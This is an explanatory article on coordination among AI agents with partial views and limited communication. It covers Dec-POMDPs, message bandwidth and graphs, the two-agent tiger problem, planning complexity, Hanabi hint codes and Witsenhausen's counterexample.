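# Partial observability and limited communication in multi-agent AI: how bandwidth caps and restricted message graphs shape coordination

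## Partial views, channels and message graphs: the basic model

In multi-agent AI, several agents, which may be robots or programs, act in the same environment. Agents with a common goal form a team, but they seldom share the same view of their situation. Each agent observes only part of the state of the world, which is called partial observability. Agents can fill the gaps by exchanging messages, but only as far as the channel allows. A radio link carries a limited number of bits per second, a language model can read a limited amount of text at a time, and some agents have no link to each other. Researchers study how well a team can do under these limits and why some teams fail.

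Suppose three agents are investigating why an online shop has started to refuse orders. The trace agent reads traces, which record the calls between the shop's services, and can tell whether the failing calls end in the payment service or the stock service. The log agent reads error messages and can tell whether the cause is a faulty software release or an expired certificate. The metric agent watches processor load and memory and can tell whether the trouble is in the northern or the southern data centre. Two services, two causes and two data centres make eight possible faults, each with its own repair. Identifying the fault takes all three findings, and the metric agent has to choose the repair because it holds the only account allowed to change the running system.

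Engineers have built teams much like this one. *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (2026) describes a system with a trace agent, a log agent, a metric agent and a "consolidator" that merges what they find. One reason to divide the work is the volume of trace data. Every customer request leaves a complete path of calls, and together these paths are more than a language model can easily process, so in an earlier design, from *Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2025), one agent filters them for the rest.

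### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In it, several agents with private observations act to maximise one shared reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- A set of agents, here three.
- A set of states S. A state is everything that matters about the world at one moment, here which fault is present. A starting distribution gives the odds before anyone has looked: one in eight for each fault.
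- A set of actions for each agent. The metric agent can wait or try one of eight repairs, and the other two can only wait. All agents choose at the same moment, and their choices make up a joint action.
- A transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′. The right repair leads to a working shop, while waiting leaves the fault in place.
- A reward function R(s, a), a single number for the whole team. Say that the team earns 10 points for a correct repair and nothing for a wrong one, and that the episode ends with the first attempt.
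- A set of observations for each agent, with a function that gives the probability of every combination of observations after a joint action. The trace agent's observation is "payment" or "stock".
- A horizon, meaning the number of steps until the end, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a correct repair one step late earns 9 points.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action, and not on how the team got there.

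A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has a local policy that can depend only on that agent's own history of observations and actions. The designers may work out all the policies together beforehand, but once the shop fails, the metric agent's choice cannot depend on a trace it has never seen. The history matters because a certificate warning may have appeared an hour ago. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. Solving the model means finding the joint policy with the highest expected reward, which is far harder than planning for a single agent.

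Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages by splitting each step in two. Each agent first takes in its observation, updates its beliefs and picks a message. It then receives the others' messages, updates its beliefs again and acts. The team's reward is the sum of a term for what it does in the world and a term for its messages, which is never positive. A message can therefore increase the total reward only if it changes how some agent later acts.

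Strictly speaking, the extension adds no power because, as Amato points out, one can treat messages as ordinary actions and observations and include their costs in the ordinary reward. Keeping them separate makes it easier to study the protocol, which is the rule agents use to decide what to send, to whom and when, and how to interpret what they receive. A team without messages may still communicate implicitly, when an agent conveys information through an action that others can observe. For example, if the trace agent could divert customers away from the payment service, the metric agent would see the drop on its graphs and could draw a conclusion from it.

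### Counting information in bits

In information theory, entropy measures uncertainty. The metric agent's entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it would need to identify the fault. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Eight equally likely faults have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The metric agent's own observation provides 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, four candidate faults and a one-in-four chance of guessing the repair. Adding the trace agent's report leaves 1 bit, two candidates and an even chance. With reports from both colleagues, the metric agent can identify the fault.

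Uneven odds lower the entropy. If nine faults in ten were in the payment service, the trace agent's finding would carry only 0.47 bits, because the metric agent could usually guess it.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. The trace report reduces the uncertainty about the fault from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information between report and fault is 1 bit. For a team, the useful measure is how much a message reduces the uncertainty left after the receiver has used what it already knows. A message that names the affected data centre also carries 1 bit about the fault, but it gives the metric agent no new information.

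By a theorem of Claude Shannon's, the entropy H(M) of a message M is also a lower bound on the average number of bits needed to encode it without loss. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with the capacity of a noiseless line. A line with a bandwidth of B hertz and K distinguishable signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second, so it can carry at most 2B log₂ K / H(M) messages per second. With 500 hertz, two levels and 50-bit messages, the limit is 20 messages per second. If every agent writes to every other agent at each step, three agents produce 6 messages per step and a hundred produce 9,900. As a team on a fixed line grows, its agents must therefore send shorter messages or send them less often.

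### How a channel can be limited

The most familiar limit is a bandwidth cap, which restricts how much an agent may send per step, counted in bits, numbers or tokens. Suppose the log agent has collected both of the missing facts but may send the metric agent only one bit. Four candidate faults remain, and one bit can only sort them into two groups. Whatever code the agents have agreed on, the metric agent picks the right repair at most half the time.

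Other limits concern which agents may talk to which. The message graph records these links, and two agents joined by an edge are neighbours. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) represents the graph as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i sends to agent j, so links can be one-way. If the shop's trace agent can reach only the log agent, and the log agent can reach the metric agent, the trace finding has to go through the log agent to reach the metric agent.

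The number of rounds limits how far a fact can travel. In each round, all agents send messages and then receive those addressed to them, so a fact crosses at most one edge. After one round, the metric agent has the log agent's finding, and an immediate repair earns 5 points on average. If it waits for a second round, it also receives the trace finding and can make a repair that is certain to work. With a discount factor of 0.9, that repair earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 points, so the agent should wait. If the discount factor were 0.4, waiting would earn only 4 points, and the agent should repair after the first round, without the trace finding.

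The diameter D of a message graph is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between any two agents. In this line of three agents, D is 2. The minimum number of rounds for all facts to reach all agents is D. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the LOCAL model from computer science, allows 2D + 1 rounds for tasks that involve the whole network, which is enough for a message to cross the graph and an answer to come back.

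The model also includes rules about turns. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists a shared medium, where agents compete for one channel, as a separate constraint from limited bandwidth. If the shop's agents must speak one at a time, two reports take two rounds even when all the agents are directly linked to each other.

A penalty per message discourages communication without forbidding it. If both colleagues again have a direct link to the metric agent and the team loses 3 points per message, it expects 5 − 3 = 2 points with one report, which is worse than the 2.5 it expects from silence and a guess. With both reports it expects 10 − 6 = 4. Because the messages are worth sending only together, a rule that judges each one separately would wrongly keep both agents silent. At 4 points per message, even sending both is worse than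 guessing, unless the agents have agreed on a meaning for silence. If the trace agent writes only when the fault is in the stock service, and the log agent only when a certificate has expired, each sends a message half the time. The metric agent still learns everything, and the team expects 10 − 4 = 6 points.

That trick fails once messages can go missing, because a lost message then looks like a deliberate silence. Pynadath and Tambe assume that delivery is instant and correct, so a sender always knows what its teammates have heard, but they note that a modeller could add delay or noise in the second belief update. A delayed report is useless if the repair cannot wait, and it can be worse than no report if the situation has changed since the sender looked. Delay often results from the other limits. Hu and colleagues point out, for example, that agents that send too much can block the network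 and delay everyone's messages.

Lost and corrupted reports should be modeled separately, even when they reduce accuracy equally. Suppose the log report always arrives but the trace report is lost one time in five. The metric agent is then right 90% of the time, since it guesses correctly in half of the cases where the trace report is missing. If the trace report instead always arrives but is wrong one time in ten, the agent is also right 90% of the time. Yet the first channel carries 0.8 bits per report and the second only 0.53, because the agent can tell when a report is missing but not when one is wrong. It can therefore wait a step and ask for a missing report to be repeated.

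### Bandwidth for agents that write text

Agents built on large language models exchange text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond tokens* (2026) divides the channel into three stages: the sender produces a string of tokens, the system transports it, and the receiver encodes it from scratch.

The Dec-POMDP applies to language-model agents with little change. In Amato's account, the prompt is the observation, the model's complete response is the action, and the limit on turns is the horizon.

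*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds two more limits to the model. The maximum response length caps what an agent can send, since messages are part of the response. The context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once, caps what the agent can read and remember, because its whole history has to fit inside.

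In large teams, the limit on reading can bind first. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, express this limit as Nm ≤ W, where N agents each send m tokens to one reader with a window of W tokens. A reader with room for 8,000 tokens can take 20 reports of 400 tokens or 80 reports of 100. Shorter reports make room for more agents but generally preserve less of what each one found. Intermediate readers who summarise reports for the reader above them get round the limit, but they add a link where errors can occur. If each link independently reverses a yes-or-no finding 10% of the time, the finding will be wrong 18% of the time after two links.

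The length of a text also understates how much processing it requires. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) explains that one agent's output becomes part of another's input, so later agents have to process the same passages again.

Token count is a poor measure of information. The trace agent's finding is 1 bit, but a plain English sentence reporting it takes around ten tokens. Sending everything does not help either. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the trade-off: a receiver with the full context must rediscover what is relevant within its budget, while a short message may omit something useful or put it in a form the receiver cannot easily use.

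In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agents solve 53 legal tasks from documents divided among them. Raising the cap on each message from 32 tokens to 128, about the length of a paragraph, increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. A cap of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Some edges are missing or limited because of rules, which a faster network or a larger context window would not change. The shop's logs may contain customers' names and addresses, and if an outside contractor runs the metric agent, privacy rules may forbid the log agent to write to it. Permissions also remove edges when an agent's account lets it post only to a supervisor. Sometimes a rule narrows an edge instead of removing it, for instance by letting the log agent pass on the type of error but not the log line.

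### The full-information baseline

Suppose a team of language models repairs the shop in 55 cases out of 100. The models may have failed to share what they knew in the other cases, or they may be unable to diagnose the fault even with all the facts. Distinguishing these explanations requires a full-information baseline, the score of a single agent given everything the team knows. If the baseline is 60, dividing the information among the team loses only 5 repairs, but if it is 95, the loss is 40.

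Pynadath and Tambe supply the theory behind this comparison by proving that if messages don't reduce the team's reward and can hold an agent's whole observation, no protocol beats one in which all agents share everything. An agent that has heard everything can work out what its teammates would have sent under any protocol that shares less, and act as it would have under that protocol. The team's problem thus reduces to that of one agent with all the observations. For ideal reasoners, limiting communication cannot raise the team's score above that single agent's.

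The experiments in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* compare each team run with one in which the receiver works alone, which sets a floor, and one in which it has the full context. In the shop, a metric agent that receives no messages is right 25% of the time, so a team that scores 25% has gained nothing from its messages.

Park and colleagues applied the method to eight language models and tasks from twelve collections of legal, financial, medical and software material. For each task, they identified a minimal set of facts that settles the answer. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all of these facts, and checked that no team member could succeed using only its own material. Dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. The rate fell by another 19.9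 points when the members had to find the facts in source documents. The first drop reflects more than information lost in transmission, because the deciding model also has to work from a conversation instead of a clean set of facts.

The ceiling is less firm for language models than the theorem suggests, because the proof assumes agents that remember everything and are never distracted. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, on tax problems, some team members held none of the needed facts but had source documents to read, and they sent messages anyway. The researchers then reran only the final decision, using the same messages but leaving out those members' contributions, and success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. A single model that receives every document may be distracted by the same irrelevant material, so its score can understate what the facts allow. Park and colleagues' main baseline avoids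 this by giving the single model only the facts that determine the answer, and they report the run with all the documents separately.

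## The two-agent tiger problem: what one message is worth

The decentralized tiger problem is a Dec-POMDP small enough to work through by hand, so one can calculate exactly what a message adds. In 2003, Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted it from a well-known puzzle for a single agent. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger waits behind one door and a treasure lies behind the other, with even odds. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The team's reward depends on what both agents do:

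| Joint action | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Opening any door resets the game. The tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, and what the agents hear in that step is noise. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011, first published in 2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that the agents observe neither the attack nor the penalty, and that the episode continues. So an agent that was listening doesn't learn that its teammate opened a door, or that what it heard earlier is out of date.

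### The value of one bit

In a two-step episode where both agents listen and then act, the first step always gives a reward of −2, so only the second step's reward matters.

Without messages, each agent is 85% sure where the tiger is. If each opens the door that its own hearing favours, both are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255. The expected reward is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2. If only one agent opens a door and the other listens, the expected reward is −7.5. The best choice is for both to listen again, which gives a reward of −2.

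Before they act, agent A can use one bit to tell agent B which door it heard the tiger behind. Both agents can then open the other door, which earns 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 points on average. The value of a message is the best expected reward with it minus the best expected reward without it, so this bit is worth 9.5 − (−2) = 11.5 points.

Almost all of that benefit comes from B knowing which door A is about to open, rather than from knowing more about the tiger. The message reduces B's uncertainty about the tiger's position by only 0.21 bits on average, and B ignores its own hearing under this plan, so the pair chooses no more accurately than A would alone.

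If B also reports its hearing, the agents can combine their evidence. The two hearings agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97, and opening the door together earns 17.9 points on average. When they disagree, the probability is back to 0.5 and the agents should listen again, which loses 2 points. The overall expected score is 0.745 × 17.9 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.8 points.

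B's report thus adds 3.3 points to the 9.5 that A's report makes possible. The 3.3 points come entirely from cases where the two reports disagree, because B's report then stops the agents from opening a door at even odds. Opening would lose 15 points on average and listening loses 2, so B's report saves 13 points in each of these cases.

### Planning for what the other agent may have heard

A single planner controlling both agents could act on one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Agents that cannot share need more than that. Suppose A has heard the tiger on the left. From A's point of view there are four possibilities:

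- The tiger is on the left and B also heard it there (72.25%).
- The tiger is on the left but B heard it on the right (12.75%).
- The tiger is on the right and B heard it there (12.75%).
- The tiger is on the right but B also heard it on the left (2.25%).

A's best action depends on what B would do in each case, and B faces the same problem about A. Nair and colleagues therefore define an agent's belief as a probability distribution over the state together with everything its teammates may have observed. After two rounds of listening, B has four possible histories, so A must consider eight combinations of state and history. The number of combinations doubles with every further round.

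With three steps, the agents can make up for some of the missing communication by listening twice. Under the best plan, each agent opens a door only if it heard the tiger behind the same door both times, and otherwise listens again. Both agents open the treasure door 52% of the time, and one opens it alone another 37% of the time. They open different doors only 3% of the time. Oliehoek and colleagues calculated that the optimal plan has a value of 5.19 points, compared with −4 for two steps.

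A fourth step lowers the value to 4.80, because the agents cannot stop playing and each extra round of listening takes 2 points off their score. The best plan is to listen three times and open a door only if all three hearings match. If the agents opened after two matching hearings, as in the shorter game, their expected score would be 3.19.

Finding such plans by trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. An agent's policy specifies one of three actions for each possible history of what it has heard. Over three steps there are seven such histories, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 policies per agent and about 4.8 million pairs. Over four steps there are about 206 trillion pairs. The number of pairs grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because the number of histories grows exponentially and appears in the exponent.

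### Scores with and without sharing

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed optimal values for longer games under three conditions: the agents never communicate, they always share everything they have heard, or they have a 75% chance of exchanging their histories whenever both listen. The table combines these results for horizons of 8 to 10 steps with those of Oliehoek and colleagues for 3 and 4 steps without communication. The remaining values follow from the rewards above.

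| Steps | No communication | Exchange works 75% of the time | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | – | 10.82 |
| 3 | 5.19 | – | 13.02 |
| 4 | 4.80 | – | 22.70 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 30.90 | 53.47 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |

(The appendix to the 2026 paper gives the hearing accuracy as 75%, but the value of 47.72 is the one that 85% produces.)

Sharing adds 14.8 points over two steps but only 7.8 over three, because a second round of listening partly replaces the teammate's report. Over four steps it adds 17.9, because agents that share can often open a door after one round of listening and have time for a second treasure, while agents that cannot share spend three steps preparing for one attempt.

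At eight steps, the unreliable channel provides about 42% of the benefit of full sharing, which is less than its success rate might suggest. When an exchange fails, the agents hold different information, and each again has to allow for what the other may have heard.

Delaying each report by one step also lowers the best value over three steps, to 8.8 points, about midway between the values for no communication and immediate sharing. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP, a longer delay can never raise the optimal value.

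### How hard it is to find the best plan

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. A problem in P can be solved in polynomial time. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. For a problem in NEXP, even writing down and checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

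| Planning problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete |
| A team that shares everything at no cost | PSPACE-complete |
| A team of two or more without messages | NEXP-complete |
| A team of two or more with a price per message | NEXP-complete |

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward is NEXP-complete for teams without messages. The result applies to exact planning with a fully known model, over a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. The paper also proves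 NEXP-completeness for three or more agents, even when their combined observations reveal the full state.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an n × n grid can be filled with tiles of given types so that all neighbouring tiles match. Writing down n takes only about log n digits, so a short description can specify an enormous grid. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile. The team receives 0 if the two choices are compatible and −1 if they are not, as when the squares are the same but the tiles differ.

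Neither agent knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding a perfect joint policy therefore means solving the tiling puzzle. If the agents could compare squares, they would only need to find two tiles that pass the check.

Pynadath and Tambe showed that free communication reduces the general problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. As described earlier, a team that shares everything faces the same problem as one agent with all the observations. Its members can act as that one agent in three steps:

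1. After each observation, every agent broadcasts what it has observed.
2. All agents now have the same history. Since they also know the model, they calculate the same probabilities for the possible states.
3. The policy they agreed on beforehand assigns a joint action to each set of probabilities. Each agent looks up the joint action and carries out its own part.

In the tiger problem, the shared belief is a single number, and neither agent has to guess what the other will do. Planning for one agent with a partial view is still hard, so the complexity falls only to PSPACE. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats partial observability and decentralisation as separate sources of difficulty, and attributes the increase from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief.

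### Why a price per message brings the difficulty back

Once messages cost something, sharing everything may no longer be the best plan. Return to the two-step game and suppose that each message costs 4 points. Several protocols are possible, with these expected rewards in the second step:

- Both agents always report: 12.8 − 8 = 4.8.
- Only A reports: 9.5 − 4 = 5.5.
- Only A reports, and it writes only after hearing the tiger on the left, so that silence means "right": 9.5 − 2 = 7.5.
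- Both agents use this code: 12.8 − 4 = 8.8.
- A uses the code, and B replies only if it disagrees, which happens 25.5% of the time: 12.8 − 2 − 1.0 = 9.8.

The last protocol gives both agents all the information they need with the least communication, but it works only if B can reply before they act and A knows that silence means agreement. In longer games, each agent must use its whole private history to decide whether to send a message. The receiver has to interpret both messages and silences using the sender's rule, so the rules have to be designed together. If some observations stay private, the agents also lose their common belief, and the planner must again choose a response for every private history of every agent.

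In the worst case, a Dec-POMDP with a penalty for each message is at least as hard to solve as one without communication. If the penalty is high enough, no agent should ever send a message, so the two problems become the same. A method that could solve every problem with message penalties could therefore solve every Dec-POMDP without communication too.

This also explains an apparent conflict in the literature. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, work that dates from 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they examined. Their model includes a cost for messages, whereas the drop to PSPACE requires messages to be free. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their model of intermittent sharing, in which the channel is unreliable, is also NEXP-complete.

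The structure of the task can reduce the complexity. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes ranging from NEXP down to P, using properties such as independent transitions, where no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world. Two rovers exploring separate sites might qualify. The tiger problem does not, because either agent can move the tiger for both. Goldman and Zilberstein also give polynomial-time algorithms that find the optimal solution for some classes in which the agents have to reach a goal.

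### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NEXP-completeness describes the hardest instances as problems grow, so it doesn't determine how hard a particular instance is. In their 2008 experiments, Oliehoek and colleagues needed between 53 minutes and five days to solve the four-step tiger problem. The time depended on how they estimated the best reward still achievable from a partial plan, since a tighter estimate lets the search discard more plans. The slowest version assumed that the agents would see the tiger at the next step, and the fastest assumed only that they would share what they heard after a one-step delay. Al-Husseini and colleagues report solving the problem without communication in 6 seconds for nine steps and 271 seconds for ten. When the agents shared everything, the ten-step version took less than a second.

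Approximate methods can plan further ahead, but with weaker guarantees. Nair and colleagues improved one agent's policy at a time while holding the other's fixed, and stopped when neither could be improved alone. On a 2003 computer, this method handled seven steps of the tiger problem in 30 seconds. But it can miss the best joint plan, because some improvements require both agents to change at once. With a different penalty for both agents opening the tiger's door, the method sometimes stopped at an inferior plan, and the researchers had to restart it from other policies to find the best one.

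Complexity also measures the planner's work, not how much the team loses by not communicating. Al-Husseini and colleagues tested a problem in which two firefighters protect three houses. Over five steps, full sharing improved the score only from −7.07 to −6.98. In another of their problems, an aircraft and a ship had to collect a patient and reach a hospital together. Over seven steps, they scored 3.27 without communication and 6.62 with full sharing. They scored 6.36, nearly as much as with full sharing, when they could communicate only in a few situations, in which one had arrived and the other was a single cell away.

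### Which sharing patterns make planning tractable

Some recent theoretical work is about what agents must share for planning to become manageable. The usual target is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives such bounds for several fixed sharing patterns, including teams in which everyone has the same information and teams that share everything after a delay of d steps. The bound for delayed sharing assumes that the agents' actions don't affect the state, and it has d in the exponent. Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the bound by a constant factor, so the result is useful only when the delay is short.

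Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, extend this work to agents that also choose what to share. They obtain quasi-polynomial algorithms for several examples, under conditions that include these:

- The team's combined observations must be informative, so that different beliefs about the state lead to measurably different odds of what the team will observe. In the tiger problem, listening meets this condition but opening a door does not, since the agents then hear only noise.
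- If one agent's action can influence another agent, the agent affected must know what the first one knew when it acted. This is what "quasi-classical" means. The tiger problem without communication violates it, because an agent can move the tiger without its teammate knowing why, or even that it happened. Liu and colleagues prove that without this property, finding even a near-optimal plan is PSPACE-hard in general, because expensive messages may never fill the gap.
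- Agents must choose which observations to share using only what everyone already knows. They may still share private observations, but those observations may not determine whether they speak. If they do, finding the best plan is NP-hard even when the other conditions hold.

In the tiger problem, the last condition allows a rule such as "report every second hearing" but not "write only if you heard the tiger on the left". It therefore excludes the codes based on silence that performed best when each message carried a 4-point penalty. Accepting the condition makes planning easier, but the agents may have to send more messages.

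## Hanabi: a card game with rationed hints

The codes that saved messages in the tiger problem worked only because both agents knew them. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, a team can gain a lot from such a code but can play very badly if its members use different ones. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* and released software for running it.

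On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Play a card. If it is the next card in its colour's stack, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint token.
- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player chooses a teammate and names one colour or one rank, then points out all of that teammate's cards that match it.

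The team starts with eight tokens and can never hold more. Its score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Some studies let such a team keep its points, which raises the scores they report.

The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, so a careless discard can make a stack impossible to finish. A card from a full deck has an entropy of about 4.6 bits, and a hint gives only its colour or its rank. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: 8 from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and 4 from completed stacks. That is too few to identify all 25 cards the team needs to play, even though one hint can cover several cards. Hanabi has no separate message channel like those for which some AI teams learn a protocol, and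 a player who gives a hint cannot play a card that turn.

### One hint for four players

Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, adapted a puzzle about hats to get more information out of each hint. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat, chosen at random. They can see every hat but their own, and they guess their own colours aloud, one after another. The first person knows nothing about their own hat, so they use their guess to send a message. They say "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. Each of the other four can see three of the hats the first person counted, so they can work out the colour of the fourth, which is their own. These four are always right, and the first person is right half the time.

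For five-player Hanabi, Cox and colleagues replace the two colours with eight numbers. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" for the same four cards. Each hand's number is determined by a list of priorities, such as playing a card before discarding one. Everyone knows the list, so every player can calculate the number for each hand they see.

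The player giving the hint can choose from four recipients and two types of hint, which makes eight distinguishable hints. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3. A colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. All eight are always available, because every hand contains some rank and some colour to name.

The hinter adds up the numbers for the other four hands and announces the remainder after dividing by 8. Suppose the numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. Their sum is 6, so the hinter gives a colour hint to the third player on the left. Each player then subtracts the numbers they can see:

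| Player on the hinter's left | Total of the three hands they see | 6 minus that total | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Play first card |
| Second | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 | Discard first card |
| Third | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Play first card |
| Fourth | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | Play third card |

If the hands have the numbers c₁ to c₄, the hinter announces g = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ (mod 8). Player i recovers cᵢ by subtracting the other three numbers from g, then adding 8 as many times as needed to get a number from 0 to 7.

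A choice among eight hints conveys at most 3 bits, yet each of the four players receives an instruction of up to 3 bits. This works because each receiver already knows three of the four numbers in the sum, and each is missing a different one.

The instructions can go out of date. If two players each hold a red 2, the same hint may tell both to play it, and the second to do so will make an error. Players therefore follow the instruction if nobody has played a card since the hint. If one card has been played, they follow it only if the team has made fewer than two errors. Over a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points.

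A second strategy uses the same arithmetic to describe cards instead of recommending moves. Players keep track of what each card could still be, using only information that everyone has. A hint concerns the card in each hand most likely to be playable, and the eight numbers divide that card's possible identities into groups. Suppose 16 identities remain, three of which are no longer useful because they are already on the stacks. One number covers those three, six numbers each identify a single card, and the last covers the other seven. A second hint about the same card would settle which of the seven it is.

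This strategy averaged 24.68 points and scored perfectly in about three games out of four. Cox and colleagues also simulated players who cheat by looking at their own cards, which gives a full-information baseline. The cheating players averaged 24.87, so not seeing their own cards lowered the honest players' average by only 0.19 points. However, the cheating players chose their moves by a simple rule, so their score isn't an upper limit. A later program based on Cox and colleagues' second strategy beat it without cheating, averaging 24.89 points in Bard and colleagues' tests.

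Early learning algorithms found nothing as good. Bard and colleagues tested them in self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself. The strongest learner they tested with five players scored 16.80 after 20 billion turns of training. With two players, it scored 22.73, and another algorithm, which explicitly tracked what all players could know, scored 23.92. As in the tiger problem, one difficulty is that some improvements require several agents to change at once. A hint with a new meaning is useless until the receivers learn that meaning too.

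### Moves that carry messages

The hat code is hard for people to use, especially in its second form. Human players instead think about why a teammate made a particular move. If someone points out a single red card when the team needs a red 1, the receiver can guess that the card is the 1, although the hint gave only its colour.

A move called the finesse takes this further. Suppose the team needs the red 1 and the white 2. Ann sees that Ben's newest card is the red 1 and that Cara has the red 2. She tells Cara only that she holds a 2. Cara may assume it is the white 2 and try to play it, which would be a mistake before the red 1 is played. But Ben's turn comes first, and he can see Cara's card. He reasons that Ann would not have led Cara into a mistake, so he must have the red 1 himself. He plays his newest card, and Cara can then play her red 2. Ann has used one token to get two cards played,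 and Ben has learned about his own card from a hint given to Cara.

This is implicit communication, and it happens through plays and discards as well as hints. All players see every play and discard, so any move can reveal something about what the player knows. An agent therefore can't choose the best move first and think about communication afterwards. The classic proof comes from a control theory problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968.

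Witsenhausen's counterexample has two controllers that try to bring a quantity close to zero in two steps. The quantity starts at a value X₀ drawn from a bell curve with mean 0. The first controller observes X₀ exactly and adds an adjustment U₁, which incurs a penalty proportional to U₁². In the notation of *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025), the new value is X₁ = X₀ + U₁, and the second controller observes only Y₁ = X₁ + Z₁, where Z₁ is random noise. The second controller can then subtract any amount without penalty, and the team incurs a penalty equal to the square of whatever remains. The controllers cannot exchange messages.

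If a single controller made both decisions and remembered everything it had observed, the best rule would be linear, meaning each adjustment would be a fixed multiple of the controller's estimate. For two controllers, Witsenhausen found a nonlinear pair of rules that performs better than any linear pair, contrary to what many people had expected.

In one example, the starting value has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the first adjustment, u₁, adds a penalty of 0.04 × u₁². The best linear rules give an average total penalty of 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive starting value to +4 and every negative one to −4, its adjustments add an average penalty of 0.36. The second controller then only has to tell +4 from −4, and noise makes it confuse them about three times in 100,000, so the total penalty averages about 0.37.

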